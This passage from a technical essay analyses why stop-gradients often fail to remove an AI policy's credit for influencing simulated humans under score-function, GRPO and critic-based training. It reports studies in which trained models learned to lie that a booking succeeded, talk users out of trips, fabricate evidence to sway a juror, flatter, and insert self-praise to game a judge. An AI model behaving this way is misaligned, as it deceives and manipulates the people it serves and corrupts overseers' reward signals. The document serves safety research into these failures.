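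A stable point can also be much worse than the optimum by anyone's standards. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems under Performative Prediction* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seller who raises prices while ignoring the resulting fall in sales. Suppose a profit margin of θ leads to 10 − θ sales. Total profit is θ(10 − θ), which is highest at θ = 5. If sales are held fixed, a higher margin always increases the calculated profit as long as anyone is buying, so the cut update keeps raising the margin until θ = 10, where nobody buys and profit is zero. Izzo and colleagues work through the same algebra in general form and find that the stable point is always at twice the optimum.

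Cutting the influence path through a modelled human also removes useful deterrents, such as the person getting annoyed and leaving. If the direct reward favours longer messages or more sales offers, and only that reaction holds the policy back, then after the cut the direct reward has to penalise excessive messages and offers itself.

Ignoring the policy's effect on a retrained reward model is a similar case. In small-scale experiments, Gauthier and colleagues found that the resulting exploitation was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people value.

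Retraining may not converge. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is lower. No stable point exists, so retraining from scratch on each new outcome makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A simulated person who reliably does the opposite of what the assistant expects would cause the same cycle.

"Performative Prediction" proves that retraining converges when the data react weakly enough, specifically when ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data distribution moves per unit change in θ, γ is the least curvature the loss can have, and β limits how fast the loss's gradient can change. Repeated gradient descent converges under a similar but stricter condition. The paper also proves that stable and optimal points lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how steep the loss can be. The stop-gradient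 is therefore safe and makes little difference when the person barely reacts, but when the person reacts strongly it matters more and the theorem is less likely to apply.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The running example violates them, since the response moves by two units per unit of θ, but it still converges because the response is a separate additive term in the reward. Structuring the reward this way is a simple way to make a cut run well behaved.

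### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The closest published analysis of a stop-gradient through a model of people's reactions concerns *oracles*, AI systems that only make forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) considers an oracle that announces a probability p for an event, which then happens with probability f(p). The oracle receives a score from a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest probabilities as long as the forecast cannot affect the outcome. A forecast is a *fixed point* if f(p) = p, meaning it is still accurate after people have heard it.

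In the paper's example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The example uses a function f with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%.

Suppose the developers train the oracle by differentiating the score of each actual outcome with respect to the forecast, treating the outcome (run or no run) as a constant. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the average update then equals the stop-gradient update, even without an explicit stop-gradient. Under the quadratic scoring rule, this update moves p towards f(p). An oracle that starts at 50% therefore drifts down to 10%, and one that starts at 70% drifts up to 90%. Both end up accurate, and the starting point alone determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

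The result changes if the developers use the same scores in a policy gradient, which is a score-function method, or if they learn a Q-function, a critic that predicts the score of each possible forecast, and pick the forecast with the highest prediction. Both methods optimise the expected score with the readers' reaction included. For this bank, the highest expected score under the quadratic rule is 0.892, which the oracle gets by announcing that a run is certain. A run then has a 94.6% chance of happening. An honest forecast of 10% or 90% has an expected score of 0.82.

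The gap also appears outside this example. In 948 randomly generated worlds with five possible outcomes, the average straight-line distance between the score-maximising forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, an earlier post by Treutlein and Hudson, gives two reasons to prefer oracles with the stop-gradient. Their forecasts are accurate, and they do not choose among fixed points to serve some goal. Treutlein and Hudson still think it safest to ask an oracle only about things it cannot influence, and the example of the bank that starts at 70% shows why.

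Simulated conversations can cut the gradient by accident too. If the modelled human samples its reply, ordinary backpropagation stops at the sample, as it does at the bank's outcome. If a developer then relaxes the simulator's tokens with Gumbel-softmax, perhaps to make some other gradient available, the gradient again includes the policy's influence on the modelled human. For a score that isn't differentiable, Oesterheld and colleagues point to decoupled approval, a reinforcement-learning method that can produce the same cut.

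*Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Atif and colleagues, 2024) gives two forms of the reaction term, which help show why the choice of estimator matters. The pathwise form multiplies the derivative of the loss with respect to the data by the derivative of the data with respect to θ, so detaching the data sets the product to zero. The score-function form multiplies the loss, as a plain number, by the derivative of the log-probability of the data with respect to θ, and detaching the data changes neither factor.

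Some software automatically adds a score-function term for every sampled node, including the simulator's reply, so the placement of the stop-gradient matters. A stop-gradient on the reply would not remove that term, because the reply's log-probability still depends on the action. A stop-gradient on every θ-dependent input to the human model removes it, since the log-probability then has no derivative with respect to θ.

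Cyffers and colleagues also show why developers might want the pathwise form for its lower variance. In a simple case with normally distributed data and a squared loss, the variance of the score-function form grows with the square of the number of dimensions, d. With unit noise and the model's parameters matching the mean of the data, the pathwise variance per dimension is 1 for any d, while the score-function variance per dimension is 42 at d = 10 and 2,652 at d = 100. Subtracting the best possible constant from the loss reduces the score-function figures to 6 and 51.

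### Long conversations

The pathwise estimator loses much of this advantage over many turns, because backpropagation multiplies together one derivative per turn. If a unit of enthusiasm in one turn produces 1.5 units in the next, the effect grows more than 3,000-fold after 20 turns, and if it produces half a unit, the effect shrinks to less than a millionth. Son and colleagues note that in chaotic environments pathwise gradients can have very high variance and, in practice, can even be biased.

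Cutting the influence path shortens these chains. If the person is the only link between turns, detaching every response removes the products. In the budget task, the spreadsheet also links the turns, so the products through the spreadsheet remain.

Engineers who train robot controllers through differentiable physics simulators have the most experience with this problem, and several of their remedies interfere with a stop-gradient. Schnell and Thuerey (2024), in *Stabilizing Backpropagation Through Time to Learn Complex Physics*, use stop-gradients to block derivatives that pass through the controller's view of the state, and keep those that pass through the physics. The resulting updates are better balanced, but they are no longer the gradient of any function and can rotate around a minimum. In a two-parameter example, the Adam optimiser circled the minimum without reaching it, partly because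 of its momentum.

To fix this, they also compute the ordinary gradient and apply each component of the modified update only if the two agree in sign. This suits their problem, where the stop-gradients don't change the best solutions, but a cut through a modelled human is meant to change the solution. In the running example, the cut gradient is negative and the total gradient is positive everywhere between θ = 1 and θ = 3, so the sign check would block every update in that range. A policy that started at 2 would stay there, and one that started above 3 would come down and stop at about 3.

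Another common remedy is to backpropagate through only a short window of steps. Li and colleagues describe SHAC, which does this and adds a learned value function to estimate the reward from the rest of the episode. That value function can reintroduce the influence path. The short window doesn't replace the stop-gradient either, because a message can please the person and earn reward within a single turn.

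Son and colleagues also discuss mixing pathwise and score-function gradients, with more weight on whichever looks more reliable. This is legitimate when both estimate the same gradient. With a detach they do not, because the score-function gradient still includes the influence path. The mixed gradient then includes the influence path scaled by the score-function gradient's weight.

Their own algorithm sets the balance automatically. It first moves the policy along the pathwise gradients and then applies a PPO update. If the pathwise step fails to raise the estimated return, the algorithm reduces the influence of those gradients, on the assumption that they are biased. Between θ = 1 and θ = 3, every pathwise step with a correct cut lowers the expected reward, so the algorithm would probably rely more on PPO, which still pushes θ up to 3.

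## Rewarding sampled actions

The score-function estimator never uses the derivative that a stop-gradient sets to zero. The person's response affects the reward before the software uses that reward to make a sampled action more or less likely, and a stop-gradient does not change the reward's value. Detaching the modelled human therefore does not change the estimate, and in the running example the policy still ends at θ = 3.

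### Deriving the estimator

Write π_θ(a) for the probability density of action a under parameters θ. Once the policy has chosen a, the response and the reward follow without any further use of θ, so the expected reward is

J(θ) = ∫ π_θ(a) R(a, H(a)) da.

The parameters appear only in π_θ, so differentiating gives

∇J = ∫ ∇π_θ(a) R(a, H(a)) da.

This is not yet an average over sampled actions, because the integrand has no probability density in front. The chain rule for logarithms supplies one, since ∇π_θ = π_θ ∇log π_θ. Substituting gives

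∇J = E[ R(a, H(a)) ∇log π_θ(a) ].

Each trial therefore contributes its reward times the gradient of the log-probability of the action. The formula contains no derivative of R or H. Schulman and colleagues note that it requires π_θ to be continuous in θ, but still works if the reward is discontinuous or the actions are discrete. The modelled human can be a black box, such as a simulator that the developer reaches only through a web service.

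In the running example, ∇log π_θ(a) = (a − θ)/σ², and the code is:

```
a     = draw(normal(theta, sigma))    # no derivative passes through the draw
h     = human(detach(a))              # without the cut: human(a)
r     = -0.5 * (a - 1)**2 + h
theta = theta + lr * grad(logprob(a, theta) * detach(r), theta)
```

If θ = 2 and σ = 1 again, and the draw is half a unit above θ, then a = 2.5, h = 5 and r = 3.875. The estimated gradient is 0.5 × 3.875, or about 1.94, with or without the detach on the third line from the bottom. On the same trial, the detach changed the pathwise estimate from 0.5 to −1.5.

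A single trial gives little information about which direction is right, because a positive reward reinforces whatever action the policy happened to take. Comparing trials is more informative. Suppose another draw lands half a unit below θ. Then a = 1.5, h = 3 and r = 2.875, so the higher action earned one point more. The response contributes +2 to that difference and the task term −1. Over many draws, the higher actions are reinforced more on average, and the policy moves up because of the person's enthusiasm. The expected update is the total gradient, −(θ − 1) + 2.

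### When a detach has something to act on

Theorem 1 of Schulman and colleagues extends this to any stochastic computation graph. With rewards in place of their costs, it reads

∇E[Σ r] = E[ Σ_w ∇log p(w | …) Q̂_w + Σ_r ∇r ].

The first sum covers every random draw w that θ deterministically influences, meaning that no other draw lies between θ and w. Q̂_w is the total of the rewards that w influences by any route. The hat means that this total is held constant at its value in the trial. The second sum covers every reward that θ deterministically influences, and each contributes an ordinary derivative.

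To get this gradient from standard software, Schulman and colleagues define a *surrogate loss*, an expression that is not the objective but has the right gradient on average:

L = Σ_w log p(w | …) Q̂_w + Σ_r r.

A stop-gradient can only remove a derivative that backpropagation would otherwise take, and in L every such derivative runs along a chain of deterministic nodes from θ to a log-probability or a reward. A sampled action ends the chain, and everything after it, including the person's response, enters L only through Q̂_w, as a plain number. A detach placed after the sample therefore removes nothing. Moving it before the sample, inside the policy, would stop the policy from learning from the direct path as well.

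Schulman and colleagues describe sampled actions as blocking the differentiable path from the parameters to the rewards. They treat this as a convenience, because it removes the need to differentiate an unknown environment. But it also makes a stop-gradient useless for cutting the influence path, since there is no differentiable path for it to block.

In the budget task, the assistant samples two edits. The estimator multiplies the gradient of the first edit's log-probability by a final reward that includes all six routes, four of which pass through the person. Detaching the person's response where the assistant reads it before choosing the second edit also has no effect, because the response depends on θ only through the first edit, which is a sample, so there is no derivative to block. Ignoring later rewards wouldn't be enough, because even with a discount factor of zero, the first edit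 gets credit for any reaction that counts in the same turn's reward.

### Baselines and noise

Most implementations subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the usual reward, before multiplying by the gradient of the action's log-probability. This reduces noise in the gradient estimate without changing its average, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero. A second theorem in the same paper allows the baseline to depend on anything the action does not influence. Such a baseline cannot remove the credit for influencing the person, because it is the same whatever the action does to them. Removing that credit requires changing the reward the action earns, for example by computing it from a response that does not depend on the action.

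The score-function estimator is also much noisier than the uncut pathwise estimator in the running example. At θ = 1 and σ = 1, with no baseline, its estimate from one trial is 2ε + 2ε² − ½ε³. This has a mean of 2 and a mean square of 13.75, so its variance is 13.75 − 4 = 9.75. The uncut pathwise estimate from the same trial is 2 − ε, which has the same mean and a variance of 1.

A baseline helps little at this point. The usual choice, the average reward, is 1.5 here and raises the variance to 10.5. The best constant is 0.5, which gives a variance of 9.5, according to a formula that Schulman and colleagues give in a footnote. The formula weights each reward by the square of the gradient of the log-probability. A baseline helps more at θ = 3, where subtracting the average reward cuts the variance from 7.75 to 2.5.

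At θ = 1, averaging over 100 trials is enough to detect the failure despite this noise. Without a baseline, the average has a standard error of about 0.31, while the expected update is 2 and would be 0 if the cut worked.

### A choice between two answers

Language models choose among discrete outputs, so a discrete example is closer to practice. Suppose an assistant can give a plain answer or a flattering one. The plain answer has a direct value of 1 and gets no extra approval from the user. The flattering answer is less useful, with a direct value of 0.6, but gets 0.8 in approval. The policy assigns each answer a *logit*, a raw score that a softmax converts into a probability. Both probabilities are currently one half.

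Raising the flattering answer's logit makes that answer more likely and the plain one less likely. When the two answers are equally likely, the derivative of each answer's log-probability with respect to this logit is +0.5 for the flattering answer and −0.5 for the plain one.

| Sampled answer | Direct value | Approval | Reward | Derivative of log-probability | Update on flattering logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
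| Plain | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | +0.5 | +0.7 |

The average update is (−0.5 + 0.7)/2 = +0.1, so training makes flattery more common. Detaching the user's approval leaves the rewards at 1 and 1.4, so the average update is still +0.1.

The cut gradient holds the response fixed, so both answers receive the same approval, c. The rewards are 1 + c and 0.6 + c, and the two updates are −0.5 − 0.5c and 0.3 + 0.5c. Their average is −0.1, because the c terms cancel. The cut should therefore make the flattering answer rarer, but the estimator makes it more common. The signs stay the same at any other starting odds, so uncut training moves towards constant flattery and cut training towards constant plain answers.

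Giving approval less weight in the reward is not an equivalent fix. In this example, training favours the plain answer once the weight falls below one half. But it would still favour a subtler flattering answer with a direct value of 0.95 and the same approval at any weight above 0.0625.

### When only the response is a sample

The rule has an exception because it depends on which node the software samples. Suppose the policy produces its action by transforming outside noise, as in the pathwise case, but the human model samples its response. For example, the policy might set a price and the model might draw at random whether the customer buys. Weber and colleagues count a route through a reparameterized variable as a differentiable path, so the chain from θ now continues through the action to the log-probability of the response.

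In the running example, let the human model draw h from a normal distribution with mean 2a and variance 1. The estimate from one trial is

−(a − 1) + r · 2(h − 2a).

The first term is the direct path. The second contains 2(h − 2a), the derivative of log p(h | a) with respect to the action, and averages to 2, which is the influence path's entire contribution. Detaching the action where it enters the human model removes the second term, and training ends at θ = 1. Detaching h instead leaves the second term in place.

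| Action | Response | Detach the human model's input | Detach the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reparameterized | Deterministic | Cuts | Cuts |
| Reparameterized | Sampled | Cuts | No effect |
| Sampled | Either | No effect | No effect |

The second row assumes that the software adds the log-probability term for the response. Without that term, there is no influence path to cut.

An auditor should therefore trace how the code produces the action rather than rely on the estimator's name. The second and third rows both use a score-function term, but only one respects the stop-gradient. *SofT-GRPO*, for example, belongs in the third row despite its Gumbel noise. A single policy can also fall into two rows. If an assistant samples a message and separately sets a price by transforming noise, detaching the human model's inputs removes the credit for the price's effect on the customer but keeps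 the credit for the message's effect.

### Language models and simulated users

An assistant that writes text samples one token after another, which puts ordinary language-model training in the third row. The standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), look different from "reward times log-probability", but the difference doesn't matter here. For each token they maximise

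min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ)Â ),

where ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. The advantage, Â, measures how much better than expected the outcome was, and the training code holds it constant. At the start of an update ρ equals 1, and its gradient is the gradient of the token's log-probability, so the first step is a score-function step. Schulman and colleagues gave the unclipped version as an alternative form of their surrogate loss. The clipping removes the gradient once a token's probability has moved far enough in the favoured direction, usually by a small fraction δ. It limits how fast the policy moves towards flattery, but doesn't change which answer wins.

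GRPO computes each attempt's advantage by comparing it with a group of attempts at the same task. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula, which subtracts the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In the two-answer example, a group with equal numbers of each answer has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so the flattering answer gets +1 and the plain one gets −1. If the flattering answer received 0.41 in approval instead of 0.8, the rewards would be 1.01 and 1, but the advantages would still be +1 and −1. A tiny gain in reward from influencing the user can therefore produce as strong an update as a large one when the attempts' rewards don't differ for any other reason.

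An auditor could mistake several features of current systems for a cut. In *MIMESIS*, Phan and colleagues train the agent with GRPO and leave the user's messages out of the policy loss, so the agent isn't trained to write them. Their extra training signal also passes no gradient through the simulator. Neither measure removes the agent's credit for influencing the user, and neither does freezing the simulator.

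That extra signal lets the simulated user influence training despite a visible stop-gradient. After each conversation, a coaching model reads the user's private thoughts and next message and writes a note on how the agent could have replied better. A copy of the agent, given the note, then scores the original reply. Tokens that the note makes more likely get more weight in training. The code applies a stop-gradient to the quantity that sets these weights, but the weights still multiply the log-probabilities of the agent's tokens, so the user's reaction determines what training reinforces.

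The reaction is useful information, which helps explain why developers keep it. Agents trained against GPT-5.5 averaged 26.10 on the paper's task score across nine simulated users they had not trained with. Replacing GPT-5.5 with the purpose-built simulator raised the average to 29.54, and adding the coaching raised it to 31.09. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) similarly compares two ways of training an agent against a frozen simulated user that writes private strategy notes alongside each message. One discards the notes, and the other uses them to assign additional credit.

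Some runs don't keep the simulated user frozen. *SimRec* (2026) trains an assistant that searches, asks questions and makes recommendations, and gives every trained token in a conversation the same advantage. When an external model acts as the user, training uses only the assistant's tokens. In the self-play version, both roles share one set of parameters, and training optimises both for successful recommendations. θ then affects the user's replies directly as well as through the assistant's messages, and the update can make the simulated user easier to satisfy. Leaving the user's tokens out of the loss would stop training that role directly, but the two roles would still share parameters.

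*Language world models* extend the same arrangement from users to whole environments. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model that predicts what a terminal, website or phone would show after an agent's action. The team used it to simulate 4,000 environments for OpenClaw, an agent platform whose tasks include scheduling and sorting email. Reinforcement learning in these simulations raised a smaller Qwen agent's score from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. If a task called for a colleague's reply to an email, the world model would presumably write it just as it writes the contents of a file. The colleague would then have no separate node in the graph, so a developer would have to identify which parts of the generated text count as a human response before applying a stop-gradient.

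### What policies learn through the response

Williams and colleagues' 2024 experiments are an early demonstration of what a model can learn from this credit. Their algorithm was not a policy gradient, but it also trained on sampled replies according to a simulated user's ratings, so there was no gradient through the user for a stop-gradient to block. In one environment, a chatbot tries to book a ticket and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the problem, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

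When Williams and colleagues used another model to filter out the problematic conversations, the chatbot stopped lying but began talking users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather. This corresponds to the route in the budget task where a message receives credit for changing what the person asks for next. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change in the manipulative models.

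Later work has moved to GRPO and to settings where persuasion is the goal. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, study misalignment that emerges when language models compete for audiences. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, train a policy to play a prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and persuade a simulated juror to convict. Each game gives the prosecutor a fixed set of evidence, which makes invented evidence easier to detect. After three rounds, the reward is the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. This is an especially clean case because almost the entire reward lies on the influence path, so the policy would learn little except formatting from the cut gradient.

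Wei and colleagues trained two small Qwen models for 100 steps. With a stubborn juror who started at a 10% probability of conviction, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the other. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. False information appeared in 73% of games after training against a neutral juror and in nearly all games after training against a stubborn one. The models also fabricated more in two settings they had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

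Honest methods can work too. When Wei and colleagues compared 42 persuasion strategies across 8,800 games, the strategies most strongly associated with a larger shift included misrepresentation, coercion and false information, but also some legitimate ones, such as appeals to logic. Both kinds earn the same reward for the same shift, so training can favour whichever is easiest to find. The analysis is correlational, although it adjusts for differences between cases, prompts and models.

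The best trade-off between persuasiveness and honesty came from combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a little training on clean examples and a penalty for misaligned strategies. Training the models to recognise fabrications did not reliably help on its own. The penalty acts on the direct path by lowering the prosecutor's reward based on how it argues, but the prosecutor still gets full credit for moving the juror.

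The modelled human can also be a judge who only gives a score. While training its world model, the Qwen team found that the model had learned to add self-praise to its predictions, such as claims that an operation had succeeded, because this raised the score from a language-model judge. The team's fixes included checking part of the output with fixed rules and removing everything except the prediction before the judge read it. These fixes change the number that training multiplies by the log-probability, whereas a stop-gradient on the judge would leave it the same.

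Predictable simulators make this exploitation easier. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes "user-simulator hacking", in which an agent learns phrasings that draw extra hints or favourable replies from a particular simulator. In its experiment, the same language model played the user at two settings of temperature, which controls how varied the replies are. The agent trained with the more predictable user earned higher rewards sooner but got worse at the tasks. More varied replies reduced the problem, but they don't act as a stop-gradient, because a message that pleases most simulated users still earns more reward on average.

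The way developers train simulators may add to the weakness. Sun and colleagues trained models to imitate people and found that those trained with standard GRPO became worse at keeping secrets in social role-plays during training. Adding written feedback from a judge helped preserve this ability. If a simulated customer gives away their highest acceptable price, training would reward an agent for asking questions that might fail with a real customer.

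Simulated and real people also react differently to the assistant's behaviour. *PRISM-X* (2026) compares conversations with both. With real people, the model was more sycophantic than the user, and each side's sycophancy predicted more sycophancy from the other in the next turn. Simulated users were more sycophantic than the model from their first reply, and this mutual reinforcement was absent. The credit a policy receives through a simulated user can therefore differ in both size and direction from the effect the policy would have on a real person.

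## Training with a learned critic

A learned critic can reintroduce the influence path that a stop-gradient would otherwise block. The critic learns from observed rewards, which include the effect of the person's response with or without a stop-gradient, so its predictions include that effect too.

Training code can subtract the critic's predictions from the reward, use them in place of later rewards, or differentiate them with respect to the action. Subtracting them does not change the average update if they do not depend on the action. The other two uses give the policy credit for influencing the person.

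### Subtracting a prediction

A critic's prediction can serve as the baseline in a score-function update as long as the action doesn't influence the critic's inputs. A critic that receives only the conversation up to the current turn meets this condition. Weber and colleagues point out that the critic can also use information the policy never receives. For a simulated person, that could include hidden traits from the simulator's instructions, such as the person's initial mood.

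Suppose starting moods in the running example add a random amount to the reward, with mean 0 and variance 9. At θ = 1 and σ = 1, this raises the variance of a single score-function estimate from 9.75 to 18.75. A baseline equal to this amount brings the variance back to 9.75. The average update is 2 in all three cases, so the policy still ends at θ = 3.

The condition fails if the critic's input includes the person's reply to the action being evaluated. Since h = 2a, the action can be computed from the reply, so a well-fitted critic predicts the reward exactly. Subtracting that prediction from the reward leaves zero on every trial, so the policy does not learn.

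Code written for several agents can fail in a less obvious way. Weber and colleagues describe a baseline that depends on what the other agents do. It is valid when everyone acts at once, because no agent's action then influences the others. That condition fails in a conversation, where the person replies after the assistant has spoken. Suppose the code averages the reward over the assistant's possible actions, with the person's actual reply held fixed, and subtracts that average from the reward. In the running example the average is h plus a constant, so the subtraction removes h and training ends at θ = 1, as it would with a working cut. This happens only because h is a separate term in the reward. With a reward such as a·h², the average update matches neither the total gradient nor the cut gradient.

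### Predicting later rewards

In a long conversation, the sum of all later rewards is noisy. *Bootstrapping* replaces most of that sum with a critic's prediction. The simplest version estimates the return, meaning all the reward from this point on, as

r + γV(s′),

where s′ is the situation after the action and V is the critic. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, gives later rewards slightly less weight.

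A two-turn version of the running example shows what this does to influence. In the first turn, the assistant's action sets a figure in the spreadsheet, s = a, and earns the task term −½(a − 1)². In the second turn, the person opens the spreadsheet and responds with h = 2s, which is that turn's whole reward. A critic fitted to these rewards learns V(s) = 2s, so the estimated return for the first action is

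−½(a − 1)² + 2γa.

Training ends at θ = 1 + 2γ, or 2.994 when γ is 0.997, because the policy gets credit for a reaction that hasn't happened yet. Detaching the person's response or V(s′) doesn't remove this credit, because a score-function update already treats the estimated return as a constant.

Leaving the person's replies out of the critic's input doesn't help either. In this example the critic never receives a reply, but it still predicts the reaction from the spreadsheet. In a real conversation it could predict the reaction from the assistant's message.

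A critic can also assign this credit across many turns, because it learns from its own later predictions. It updates its prediction after turn 4 using its prediction after turn 5, and so on back to the start. With γ at 0.997, a reaction 20 turns later counts for 94% of its value in the first action's return. Pathwise gradients often explode or vanish over that many turns, so a critic may assign credit for influence more reliably than backpropagation would. Setting γ to zero removes the later terms from the formula, but Krueger and colleagues found that some Q-learning agents pursued later effects even then.

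Many programs use the update r + γV(s′) − V(s), which calls the same critic twice. V(s) evaluates the state before the action, so it is a harmless baseline, but V(s′) evaluates the state after the action and can carry the action's influence. An auditor therefore has to check which state each call to the critic receives.

### Following the critic's slope

Developers also use critics to supply derivatives that they can't get from the environment. They fit a critic Q(a) to observed rewards and then backpropagate through the critic instead of through the simulator and the reward:

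∇J = E[ (∂Q/∂a)(∂a/∂θ) ].

*Deterministic policy gradient* does this with a policy that adds no noise of its own. Schulman and colleagues note that the pathwise estimator still works in that limit, whereas the score-function estimator does not. *Stochastic value gradients* do the same with a noisy policy. In the running example, the code is:

```
a     = theta + sigma * eps
h     = detach(human(detach(a)))
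r     = -0.5 * (a - 1)**2 + h
phi   = phi - lr * grad((Q(a, phi) - r)**2, phi)   # fit the critic
theta = theta + lr * grad(Q(a, phi), theta)        # follow its slope
```

This code detaches the human model at both its input and its output, but the human model plays no part in the last line. All the policy gets is the slope of the critic, which learned from rewards that include h. A well-fitted critic is

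Q(a) = −½(a − 1)² + 2a,

with slope −(a − 1) + 2, so training ends at θ = 3. On every trial, this slope equals the pathwise estimate without a detach.

The critic can't separate the two contributions afterwards because it stores only their total. Q expands to −½a² + 3a − ½, where the task contributes 1 to the coefficient of a and the person contributes 2. Weber and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the critic's inputs contain everything about the past that is relevant to later reward, the slope of an exact critic equals the average derivative that backpropagation through the real environment would give. That derivative covers every path, including the one through the person.

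An inexact critic adds errors of its own. Weber and colleagues warn in a footnote that a function can closely match another without having a similar slope. For example, adding 0.01·sin(100a) to Q changes no prediction by more than 0.01, but it changes the slope by up to 1, half the size of the whole influence term. A low prediction error is therefore weak evidence about how training will change the policy.

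### Giving the critic the person's response

One fix is to give the critic the modelled human's response as a second input, making it Q(a, h), and to detach h in the policy update. The policy then follows the slope of Q(a, ⊥(h)) with respect to a. If the critic has learned −½(a − 1)² + h, that slope is −(a − 1), and training ends at θ = 1 as intended.

The trouble is that the data don't single out this critic. Because h equals 2a on every trial, any critic of the form

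Q = −½(a − 1)² + λh + 2(1 − λ)a

makes exactly the same predictions. Here λ is the share of the person's contribution that the critic attributes to h. The detach blocks that share, and the remaining 1 − λ leaks through as if it were a direct effect of the action. The average update is −(θ − 1) + 2(1 − λ), so training ends at θ = 1 + 2(1 − λ). If the critic splits the contribution evenly, with λ = 0.5, the policy ends at 2.

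λ can also fall outside the range 0 to 1. At λ = −0.5 training ends at θ = 4, which is worse than having no cut, and at λ = 1.5 it ends at θ = 0. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because these critics all have zero error already and further training leaves λ unchanged.

What settles λ is then some incidental detail of how the developers fit the critic. Suppose the critic is a weighted sum of 1, a, a² and h, and gradient descent starts with all the weights at zero. The result depends on the units of the inputs:

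| Inputs to the critic | λ | Training ends at θ = |
|---|---|---|
| a and h unchanged | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| a and h rescaled to have the same spread | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| a unchanged, h divided by 10 | 0.06 | 2.88 |

The critic fits the data perfectly in all three rows. A developer who rescales the inputs for numerical convenience could move the policy from one side of the intended answer to the other without changing the critic's error. Armstrong and Gorman's game has the same flaw, since the players' rankings of items and their knowledge of them always appear together in the data.

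Weber and colleagues warn that a critic's gradient can be wrong when some of its inputs are deterministic functions of others, and they suggest adding noise to the inputs. Suppose, for example, that the response is h = 2a + ξ, where ξ is independent noise with variance τ², and that the reward depends on this noisy response. The critic's mean squared error is now (1 − λ)²τ², which is zero only at λ = 1.

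In practice, a little noise may not be enough. If τ = 0.1, a critic with λ = 0.5 has a mean squared error of 0.0025. The reward has a variance of about 4.5 at θ = 1 and σ = 1, so the critic explains more than 99.9% of that variance and still lets half of the influence through. Gradient descent also corrects λ at a speed proportional to τ², so the correction is roughly 100 times slower at τ = 0.1 than at τ = 1. A developer who stops training when the critic's error levels off would probably stop too early.

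The noise has to be in the human's response. Making the policy explore more doesn't help, because the response h changes with the action a. A simulated person who samples replies at random provides some of the right variation, since the same message then gets different replies. Decoupled Q-learning adds more of this variation by getting feedback on a different action from the one it carries out.

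In conversations with several turns, if developers add noise to the responses and fit the critic to the returns that follow, it learns about a noisier conversation than the one they care about. Weber and colleagues suggest that bootstrapping may be necessary for this reason. The critic also predicts rewards from later turns, which depend on replies it hasn't received. Detaching the current reply doesn't remove credit for changing those later ones, so the policy can still get credit for an early edit that changes a later reaction, even if the split in each turn is perfect.

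### A short rollout with a value at the end

SHAC and similar methods let a critic estimate the reward beyond a short window of backpropagation. Weber and colleagues give the one-step version:

∇J = E[ ( ∂r/∂a + (∂V/∂s′)(∂s′/∂a) ) ∂a/∂θ ].

In the two-turn example, a developer who simulates both turns and detaches the spreadsheet where the person looks at it blocks the gradient through the person, and training ends at θ = 1. Suppose the developer instead simulates only one turn to save computation and adds γV(s) at the end. The person responds only in the second turn, so the shorter simulation never calls the human model. Backpropagation now follows the influence path through the critic, V(s) = 2s, even though all the stop-gradients are still in the code, and training ends at θ = 1 + 2γ.

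The leak doesn't shrink much with longer simulations if the person keeps reacting. With γ = 0.997, a value estimate 16 steps ahead still has 95% of its weight. Detaching the spreadsheet before it enters V closes the leak, but also removes the credit for making later edits easier. Detaching only the person's part of the final state is more selective, but the critic may then infer that part from the rest, as in the λ example.

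An experiment by Son and colleagues may show such a leak in practice. A self-driving pace car must get the simulated human drivers behind it to travel at a target speed. Each driver adjusts to the gap and the relative speed of the car ahead. Apart from a penalty for ending a trial early, the reward depends only on the drivers' speeds, so almost all of it lies on the influence path. Changing lanes can put the pace car in front of different drivers, but backpropagation misses this effect because the switch is discrete, much as if the effect had been detached by accident.

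Son and colleagues trained one version of the car by backpropagating through 32 steps at a time, in trials of up to 1,000 steps, with a learned value at the end. This version did about as well as the other standard methods on roads with two and four lanes, but poorly with ten. They assume the value function supplied the missing gradient. They didn't test this separately, and gradients for speeding up and slowing down were available throughout, so the result is only suggestive.

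A learned function can carry credit from later turns without the leak if it learns from derivatives instead of rewards. Weber and colleagues call this a *gradient-critic*. It predicts the derivative that backpropagation would return, whereas an ordinary critic predicts a reward, which the code then differentiates. The two derivatives generally agree without a stop-gradient but differ with one. In the two-turn example, the detached derivative of the second turn's reward with respect to s is zero, so a gradient-critic learns to predict zero and training ends at θ = 1. If the example included any credit for making later edits easier, the gradient-critic would still learn it.

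The method requires backpropagating through the later turns to produce the training data, and the rewards there must be differentiable. Weber and colleagues also suggest training one critic on rewards and derivatives together. This is sensible when the two agree, but a stop-gradient makes them conflict. In the two-turn example, the rewards imply a slope of 2 and the detached derivatives imply a slope of 0. With equal weights and σ = 1, the critic learns a slope of 1, so the stop-gradient removes only half of the influence.

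### The Dreamer agents

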